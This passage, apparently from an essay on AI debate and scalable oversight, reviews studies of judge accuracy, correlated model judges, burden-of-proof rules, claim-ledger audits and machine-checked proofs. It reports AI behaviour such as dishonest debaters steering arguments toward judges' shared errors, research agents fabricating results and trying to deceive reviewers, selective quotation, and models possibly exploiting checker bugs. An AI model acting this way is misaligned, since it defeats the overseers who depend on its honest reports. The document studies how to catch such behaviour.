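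A judge can put a model in this position before the real test. The judge tells one copy of A that the speed-up disappeared, although nobody has run the program yet, and asks it to defend its explanation. The copy might answer that with an empty cache, the threads spend so long fetching data that they rarely compete for a lock. The disputants can then add a direct measurement of lock waiting to the cold-cache run, so that A can't use this excuse later unless the measurement supports it. The method would work only to the extent that models produce the same excuses for an imagined result as for a real one.

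### Changing the plan openly

Strict commitment can limit what researchers learn. They may discover halfway through that a measure doesn't work, or notice something more interesting than the effect they planned to study. Vaccaro accepts that a registered plan may require them to report an analysis they now consider poor, and that some important findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration. She would allow both kinds of change but wants them to be visible.

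Researchers can write some changes into the plan from the start. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they prepare for a test that is too hard or too easy by stating beforehand that they will give the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20 per cent, and use harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90 per cent. They can then adjust the test after the pilot without choosing the adjustment that suits them.

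The disputants can use a dated amendment to make changes that nobody foresaw. In the eye-movement study, the main comparison reached its stopping point after five weeks, but the evidence on the other two comparisons was weaker. The two sides agreed to continue for another week and published the decision. With standard significance tests, extending a study after looking at the data raises the risk of a false positive. Matzke argues that Bayes factors avoid this problem because their meaning does not depend on why the researchers stopped.

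An amendment is safer when the side that might lose from it has to agree. INTREPID requires both laboratories and the leaders of all three theories to consent to each change, and records its date. An AI debate could also require both debaters to consent, but two copies of one model might agree too easily, so the judge may need a veto as well.

Exploratory work needs only to be clearly labeled as exploratory, as the Cogitate team did with its second measure of connectivity. An exploratory finding is a reason to run a new preregistered test, and it becomes much more credible if the test confirms it.

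Disputants may also revise their theories. Chis-Ciure treats a theory that changes after a result as a successor, which keeps its predecessor's support only for the parts that stayed the same. The old version's failure remains on record. After the cold-cache run, for example, B might say that the patch improved a second cache that the test had not emptied. This could be true, but it is a new claim, so B has to give a new prediction, such as a 0.1 chance that the speed-up will persist when both caches are empty. The 82 per cent for A remains the result for B's original claim.

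## What arbiters do and how well judges decide

In an adversarial collaboration, the arbiter's job is to hold the disputants to what they have agreed in writing, and the work takes as much diplomacy as scientific skill.

### The arbiter's duties

Three respondents to the survey by Isch and colleagues had served as arbiters, and much of the work they described was managing conflict. They stayed calm when discussions became heated and sometimes paused meetings until tempers cooled. Some moved the two sides into separate email threads and negotiated with each alone. Isch and colleagues suspect this mediation is one reason the disputants reported so little conflict. Arbiters also keep the work moving, since busy researchers miss deadlines and joint projects stall easily.

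Disputants who gave advice in the survey wanted a neutral person, trusted by both sides, who could settle disputes over the design. This duty gives the arbiter the most influence over the result, and it is also part of the arbiter's role in the 2001 protocol by Mellers and colleagues. One respondent's team also left the statistical analysis to a neutral co-author, because rivals could argue indefinitely over the many ways to analyse the same data.

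One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which condition was which. In the study of eye movements and memory, an arbiter working this way would have seen that one group recalled fewer words than another, but not which group had moved their eyes, so she could not have favoured a side, even unintentionally, when deciding how to treat an odd result.

### Running the test and giving the verdict

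An arbiter can do all this without knowing who is right, because the answer comes from the data. Even an arbiter who privately favours the wrong side can run a good study. A biased arbiter could choose a slanted design, but both disputants know the subject and can object before anyone collects data.

In AI debate, the judge's opinion decides the result, and no later step corrects a wrong verdict. If a developer trains the debaters on the verdicts, each wrong one rewards the wrong side. The method therefore depends on how often judges are right, which several groups have measured.

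### How often people judge correctly

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and a range of language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one that was false but plausible. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

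Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. In the consultancy version, participants questioned a single copy that defended either the true statement or the false one. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

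| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Debate moved people towards the truth. About 35 per cent of those who began with the wrong answer corrected it, while only 11 per cent of those who began with the right answer abandoned it. After a consultation the two rates were 41 and 44 per cent, so people were no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. People who had a consultation also became more confident than those who read a debate.

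Even so, 57.6 per cent is a modest score when guessing between two options would get 50. With 92 people, the margin of error runs from about 47 to 68 per cent, so the result is consistent with guessing. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), but accuracy started below 50 per cent. Among people who had the general topic wrong, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so they still did slightly worse than guessing after reading the whole debate. Among people who had the topic right, it rose from 62 to 70 per cent.

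Human judges scored 84 per cent in the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, where debaters could show verified quotations from a story. In the new study, debaters could only make assertions, and judges could not check sources or ask questions. These differences probably explain part of the gap, although the questions and the debaters also differed.

### What judges believe before the debate

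In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims about it, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference material, and the judges could question them.

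| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultations. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultations was larger for mainstream judges because consultations made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate.

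A single consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded half of the judges who began with the right one. Consultants arguing for the right answer did somewhat better, persuading three-quarters of the judges who began with the wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues also measured whether the judges' confidence was justified, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (c − o)²,

where c is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultations, which is clearly worse. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

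Judges may also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 people 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

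GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with the list and 74 per cent without it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation. The list may have failed because much of it was unhelpful. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

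Recchia and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people did best when they hadn't discussed the question with the chatbot at all. They may simply have answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of two-option questions and the chatbot gets 75 per cent right. The person alone, guessing the rest, scores 60 per cent. Deferring instead gives

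0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent,

which beats both without the person catching a single error by the chatbot. Once the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the pair scores exactly what the chatbot scores.

These experiments did not test a full debate, but they suggest hiding from the judge which answer the AI system originally gave. The judge then has no preferred answer to confirm, much like the arbiter who didn't know which condition was which.

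### Language models as judges

Most proposals for using debate at scale need models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had several models that were weaker than the debaters judge the same debates, and the results were mixed.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
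| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy, and a skilled defence of a falsehood could reduce it. Gemma, a very small model, ended up doing worse than chance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the answers depended on a story that only the debaters had read, so the judges could not know them beforehand. Debate helped both human and model judges in that study, though the humans still did better.

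Carro and colleagues tried to make the models less sure of the truth by instructing them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. After a debate, GPT-4o's accuracy then rose by seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by ten. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, but it fell from 13 to 8 per cent when the model had been told to hold the false belief. The researchers told models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough, so the result may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Rahman and colleagues got a much better result when they gave model judges human-like personas. These judges were 78.5 per cent accurate after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent for models without personas.

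### The arithmetic of panels

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask three and take the majority. Suppose each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.7, the chance that a majority of three judges is right is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78 per cent. If p is 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35 per cent, which is worse than a single judge. Voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. The last column of the table shows the results when the judges always make the same mistakes.

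| One judge | Three independent judges | Nine independent judges | Any number who err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| 57.6% | 61% | 68% | 57.6% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 70% |

Carro and colleagues tried this with people. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5 per cent). Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised this to 47 groups (65.3 per cent), the best result of any method they tried with people. The voters came from three experiments in which about 59 per cent of people were right after the debate. The formula gives 63 per cent for three independent judges with that accuracy, so voting added about as much as one would expect.

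The groups also show both directions of the theorem. The majority was right in 83 per cent of groups where most members began with the right general belief, and in 42 per cent of groups where most began with the wrong one. Whoever picks the panel can therefore have a large effect on the verdict.

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. Of 127 participants who discussed a debate in small groups, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards. Among panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion that had to end in agreement reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority switched sides about ten times as often as judges in the majority, whether or not they were right. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges built from different models from 58 to 64 per cent, but those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come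 from the mix of models. A cautious operator would collect votes before any discussion and keep them.

### How independent model judges are

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. To express how much independent evidence the panel held, he used

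n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1/r, which is about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Its best member scored 71.8 per cent alone, and on two other data sets the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. Differences in question difficulty make judges' errors coincide, but they explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall. Smarter ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of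 it.

Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges are worth about 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are worth about 2.6, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. A second family therefore adds more independent evidence than a second prompt. That panel still beat each of its members. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, at three times the cost.

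Another weakness of panels that average numerical scores is that one faulty judge can shift the average without limit, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL*. If four judges give 7 out of 10 and a fifth malfunctions and returns 1,000, the average is about 206, while the median is still 7. Robust methods of combining scores, the simplest of which is the median, protect against one bad judge but not against an error that most of the panel shares.

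### Errors that a debater can aim at

These accuracy figures are averages over questions that researchers chose, but a debater trying to win can look for questions the judge gets wrong. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and the limits of a supervisor's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

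The earlier example of counting primes below a billion shows why a systematic error is much worse than a random one. Suppose Alice's total is one too high, and repeatedly halving the range leaves the judge a single number to test. If the judge makes a random slip on one test in a hundred, Alice can't predict it, so she loses 99 times out of 100. Now suppose the judge's only error among those billion numbers is believing that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice can put the extra prime in whichever half contains 91 at every step, and she wins every time.

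A jury can correct a judge who thinks 91 is prime only if most of its members don't share the mistake. Model judges' errors are strongly correlated, which is a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary grading because a debater can steer the argument towards the errors they share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research done by AI agents, where optimising against human review leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

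Designers can also partly reduce the problem by strengthening the debate protocol. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses design choices such as when to consult a human, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. In the example, Bob could be allowed to answer that 91 is 7 × 13, which the judge can check by multiplying. This works for errors that have a short, checkable correction.

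### Dividing the work between people and AI systems

AI debaters don't lose their tempers or miss deadlines, so an arbiter between them would need less diplomacy. The remaining duties require varying amounts of judgement, and an AI system could take on several of them.

| Duty | Who could do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Record predictions and enforce deadlines | Ordinary software | A log that neither side can alter |
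| Question each side separately | An AI system | Both transcripts go to the judge |
| Draft possible tests | An AI system | Both sides may object |
| Analyse results without knowing the conditions | An AI system | Someone else holds the key to the labels |
| Settle a dispute over the design | A person, with AI advice | Written reasons before the data arrive |
| Decide how much proof a claim needs | A person | A rule fixed before the debate |

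Blind analysis suits a model particularly well because a fresh copy has only the information the operator gives it, whereas a human analyst may recognise the conditions from earlier meetings. The operator can also repeat the analysis with the labels swapped and check that the conclusion swaps too.

Human arbiters question the two sides separately to calm people down. With AI debaters, separate questioning would instead stop one side from adjusting its prediction after seeing the other's. The 2026 dispute over minority faces is a precedent for drafting tests.

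Design disputes are riskier to delegate. If the arbiter is a copy of the debaters' own model, all three may overlook the same flaw, so neither debater will object. A model from another family would help, though a correlation of 0.34 between families is still substantial. A person should also decide how much proof is enough, because this depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The people who bear the consequences should have a say in how bad those mistakes are.

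### When neither side has shown its case

An arbiter can report that a study was inconclusive, but most debate experiments require the judge to pick a winner. When both sides argue poorly, the verdict is close to a guess. Judges may also reward a debater for exposing the opponent's bad argument, but that isn't evidence for the debater's own answer, which may be just as badly supported.

One solution is to let the judge decline to decide a case. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the verdicts remained. The other cases would have to go to a better-informed judge or wait for more evidence.

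But if the judge may decline to pick a winner, a losing debater has a reason to confuse matters and escape with a draw. According to UK AISI's research agenda, earlier experiments at OpenAI with human participants found that malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language. The judge therefore needs a rule about who loses when a claim remains unproven.

The judge's instructions for mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) place the burden of proof on the side making the claim. Alice, who proposes a solution, may use standard undergraduate results without proof. If she relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge must mark her solution as incorrect, partly because she might have invented the theorem.

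This rule counteracts a common bias towards accepting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined 20 conditions, and in 14 of them at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong answers. But under this rule the judge will also reject some correct answers whose proofs are missing or too long to follow.

How strict the rule should be depends on the costs. Let L be the harm from accepting a false claim and G the harm from rejecting a true one. Accepting a claim that has probability p of being true does less expected harm than rejecting it when

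(1 − p)L < pG, or p > L / (L + G).

If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge should accept a claim only when more than 90 per cent confident that it is true. The claim that a software patch is safe to install might need that much confidence, and if its defender can't convince the judge to that degree, the patch should not be installed.

The dispute over why the patch made a program faster is different, because neither explanation is the default and no one has to act before the answer is known. If A and B both argue badly, the judge should leave the odds unchanged and order the cold-cache run.

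## Agreeing on what counts as evidence

The cold-cache run won't settle the disagreement between A and B if they dispute the record of the run. B might complain that A's side chose the machine, or that someone left out the slow runs. Rival scientists have the same problem, and those who work together usually agree on some rules of evidence before they start.

### The rules and the errors they prevent

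Shared definitions and measures stop disputants from arguing past each other, the way Kahneman, Gilovich and Medvec did over the word "regret". But a flawed shared measure can lead both sides to the same mistake. If Kahneman and Killingsworth had agreed to rely on yes-or-no questions about happiness, neither would have seen that happy people become happier as their incomes rise. Using two measures makes such shared mistakes less likely.

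When raw data are open, an opponent can repeat the arithmetic and look for patterns that don't show in a summary, such as the two bends in the data that Killingsworth had summarized as a straight line.

Running the same study in several laboratories helps researchers tell whether a result holds generally or is an accident of one laboratory. If only one of Schlitz and Wiseman had run the staring study, readers would have seen one clear result and no sign that the other researcher would get a different one. But repetition can't expose a flaw in the procedure that all the laboratories follow.

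Data held back for a final test protect against methods that fit accidents in the data. Suppose that researchers try 20 worthless analyses, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of them seems to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If they then test the most promising one on unused data, the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent again. The Cogitate team held back about two-thirds of its fMRI and MEG data for this reason.

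Reporting several analyses together shows how much a conclusion depends on choices that can't be settled from the data, as in the dispute over nudges. The opposing sides still have to decide which analyses are reasonable, because variants of the same flawed analysis can all produce the same wrong result.

These rules limit what a side can gain by controlling the record, but they don't determine how much weight to give the record. The proponents in the eye-movement study accepted the joint result but still trusted the older experiments.

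### What AI systems can show a judge

Each rule has a rough counterpart for AI systems.

| Rule among scientists | Error it prevents | Counterpart for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and measures | The two sides use one word for different things | A written definition, or a formal statement that software can compare |
| Open raw data | A summary hides a pattern or a mistake | Original sources, files and logs that both debaters can open |
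| The same study in several laboratories | One team's accident looks like a general effect | Code that other people run on their own machines |
| Data held back for a final test | A method fits accidents in the data | Test cases that the debaters have not seen |
| Several analyses reported together | A side picks the analysis that suits it | A list of all runs that ties each claim to its evidence |

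Checking a quotation is the simplest of these. It proves that the words are in the source, but not that they mean what the debater claims.

A judge can test claims about code by running it. If a critic says that a program crashes when a list is empty, the judge can give it an empty list. However, a program can pass a test that doesn't match the task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran debates on a set of programming problems called BigCodeBench, and compiled a corrected version after the transcripts exposed mismatches between the written tasks and the tests. The disputants therefore have to agree on the test as well as its result.

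Developers of AI systems that do research often release code without the records needed to check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems. Developers had released code for 20 of them (83 per cent), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38 per cent). A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what the program did. Without them, others can run the code but may be unable to reproduce the published run.

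Ding and colleagues also rank the ways of checking such work. Formal proof comes first, followed by tests that a computer can run and measurements of the physical world. A model's own evaluation is in the lowest group. Their example is ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

### Quoting a text that the judge cannot see

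Early experiments on debate mostly used quotations as evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues hid a story from the judges, as Michael and colleagues had, but used language models as debaters. The researchers told judges to trust only quotations that software had matched to the story. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

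| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Much of the benefit to judges came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran some debates with only quotations and others with only arguments. Model judges did best with quotations alone, less well with the usual mix of both, and worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily in its own words. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read.

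Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether this advantage extends to questions with no hidden text. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all. Even where debate clearly helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves.

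Part of the benefit in the early experiments came from giving the judge missing facts. That is useful, but it differs from helping a judge evaluate an argument when all the facts are available. Kenton and colleagues point out that future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning as well as in access to information. Carro and colleagues repeated this objection and chose questions that were difficult because the judges lacked expertise.

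A further test by Kenton and colleagues favours debate more clearly. They let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a model normally does. Judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers but rejected wrong ones much more often.

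### A critic when nothing is hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated why debate sometimes helps a judge who already has all the evidence. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule behind a pattern of grids. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy condition had no critic.

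The researchers measured the judges' performance by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepted and FN the number of correct solutions it rejected. They calculated F1 for the verdict "incorrect" in the same way and averaged the two. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70 per cent of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

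The table shows the gain from adding a critic, in hundredths of macro-F1. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
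| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

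In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. Those judges also checked much less once there was a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. A useful critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail or a counterexample to the proposed rule.

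The debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them. They solved between 60 and 74 per cent of the problems, and judged proposed solutions correctly between 76 and 91 per cent of the time. All five pairs showed this advantage, including those in which debate had no effect, so the advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. For this kind of task, one independent criticism works as well as a full debate and takes less computation. In the programming tasks where the researchers tried replacing the critic with a second consultant, the second consultant did not provide the same benefit, so the critic's benefit did not come merely from more computation.

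The explanation is still a hypothesis because the experiment covered only five pairs. Both conditions held or both failed in every pair, so the results don't establish whether one matters more. The researchers also didn't train any models on the verdicts, and rebuttals might be more useful in training. But a developer can easily test both conditions in advance. They can measure whether the critic does better than the judge on problems with known answers, and read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge checks anything.

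### Tying each claim to its evidence

A judge can check one program or one puzzle, but a research project may contain hundreds of claims. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that audits them. One model, the executor, does the research and writes a paper. A second model, preferably from a different company's model family, reviews it. The executor tells the reviewer where the files are and what the review is for but gives no summary, so that the reviewer judges the work itself rather than the executor's account of it.

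Yang and colleagues added the audit because executors had produced misleading results, and would try to deceive the reviewer to get a better score. It has three stages:

- **The experiment.** The reviewer reads the evaluation code and output files. It looks for reference answers that a model invented, scores that a model's own output has inflated, reported numbers that match no file, measures that the code never calculated and conclusions that go beyond the tests.
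- **The claims.** The system labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated, and records the evidence in a list called a claim ledger. A claim can't count as fully supported while its experiment has an unresolved failure from the first stage.
- **The paper.** A new copy of the reviewer, which has seen none of the earlier discussion, compares every number in the paper with the ledger and the original files. It also looks for results taken only from the best run.

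The reviewer separately checks that each cited work exists, that its details are right and that it supports the sentence citing it. The last check matters most, because a real paper cited for something it does not establish will pass the other two.

In the software patch example, suppose A writes that the program was 30 per cent faster after the patch and that the speed-up persisted with a cold cache. A ledger would split this sentence into two claims. The logs support the first. But if the cold-cache runs were only 12 per cent faster, less than half of the speed-up remained, so by the agreed definition it did not persist, and the ledger would mark the second claim as invalidated.

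The evidence that ARIS works is thin. Yang and colleagues describe one overnight run of about eight hours, in which the system ran more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and raised the reviewer's score from 5 to 7.5 out of 10. They did not compare it with a version that lacked the audit, and the score came from the reviewer that the executor was trying to satisfy. A more basic limit is that a reviewer can detect that a number came from the best of ten runs only if the files from the other nine still exist.

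### A checker that both sides accept

In mathematics, the two sides can sometimes settle a dispute with software. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has every step written out so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for such proofs. Eloquence may help someone persuade a judge that a false theorem is true, but it doesn't help them get a faulty proof past the checker.

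The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct within about a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why.

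The people checking Alpöge's proof used much the same rules as rival scientists. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics reviewed by human experts, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so everyone had the same definition. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof. Several checkers written by different programmers then checked that proof. The export contained no executable code, so hidden malicious code could not interfere.

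On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) published a log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom would have been an obvious way to cheat, because a proof can use one to assume what it is supposed to show. He also listed the checks that were still running.

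The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs found that year in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do so unless someone asked it to. Programmers have since written more checkers, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

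Agreement on the statement still depends on people. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easily people can get the statement wrong. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive", which makes the statement false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

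This problem is common in AI-generated mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had been checked could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also too long to inspect quickly. According to the Xena blog, an AI system's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who had checked them carefully.

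Machine-checked proof therefore reduces a dispute about millions of lines to one about a definition, which leaves far less to examine when the definition is short. But few disputes are purely mathematical. No proof can establish why the patch made the program faster, because that depends on measurements, and a debater can choose which measurements to show.

### True evidence that misleads

Suppose A runs the cold-cache test five times and shows the judge only one run, in which the speed-up persisted. The log is genuine and A describes it accurately. If the judge relies on the earlier predictions (0.9 from A and 0.2 from B) and thinks A ran the test only once, the judge will give A a probability of 82 per cent, as before.

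But A would have had a favourable run to show in almost any case. If B is right, the chance of at least one in five independent runs is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent,

and if A is right it is almost 100 per cent. A judge who knows that A picked the run should raise A's probability only to about 60 per cent. If the speed-up disappeared in the other four runs, the full record favours B by about 900 to 1.

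Selective quotation caused many of the errors in the hidden-text experiments. Khan and colleagues studied all 161 wrong verdicts by their human judges. In 74 per cent of those that followed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted the story accurately but avoided the passages that would have refuted them. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. Zhang and colleagues mention the same problem in the earlier consultancies run by Michael and colleagues.

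An opponent reduces this problem because it can quote what the other side left out. Even so, in 67 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a decisive passage that the debater never used.

A debater can also use true evidence to influence what the judge believes about a different question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe wins, but chooses its evidence so that the judge also believes that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a claim nobody has tested.

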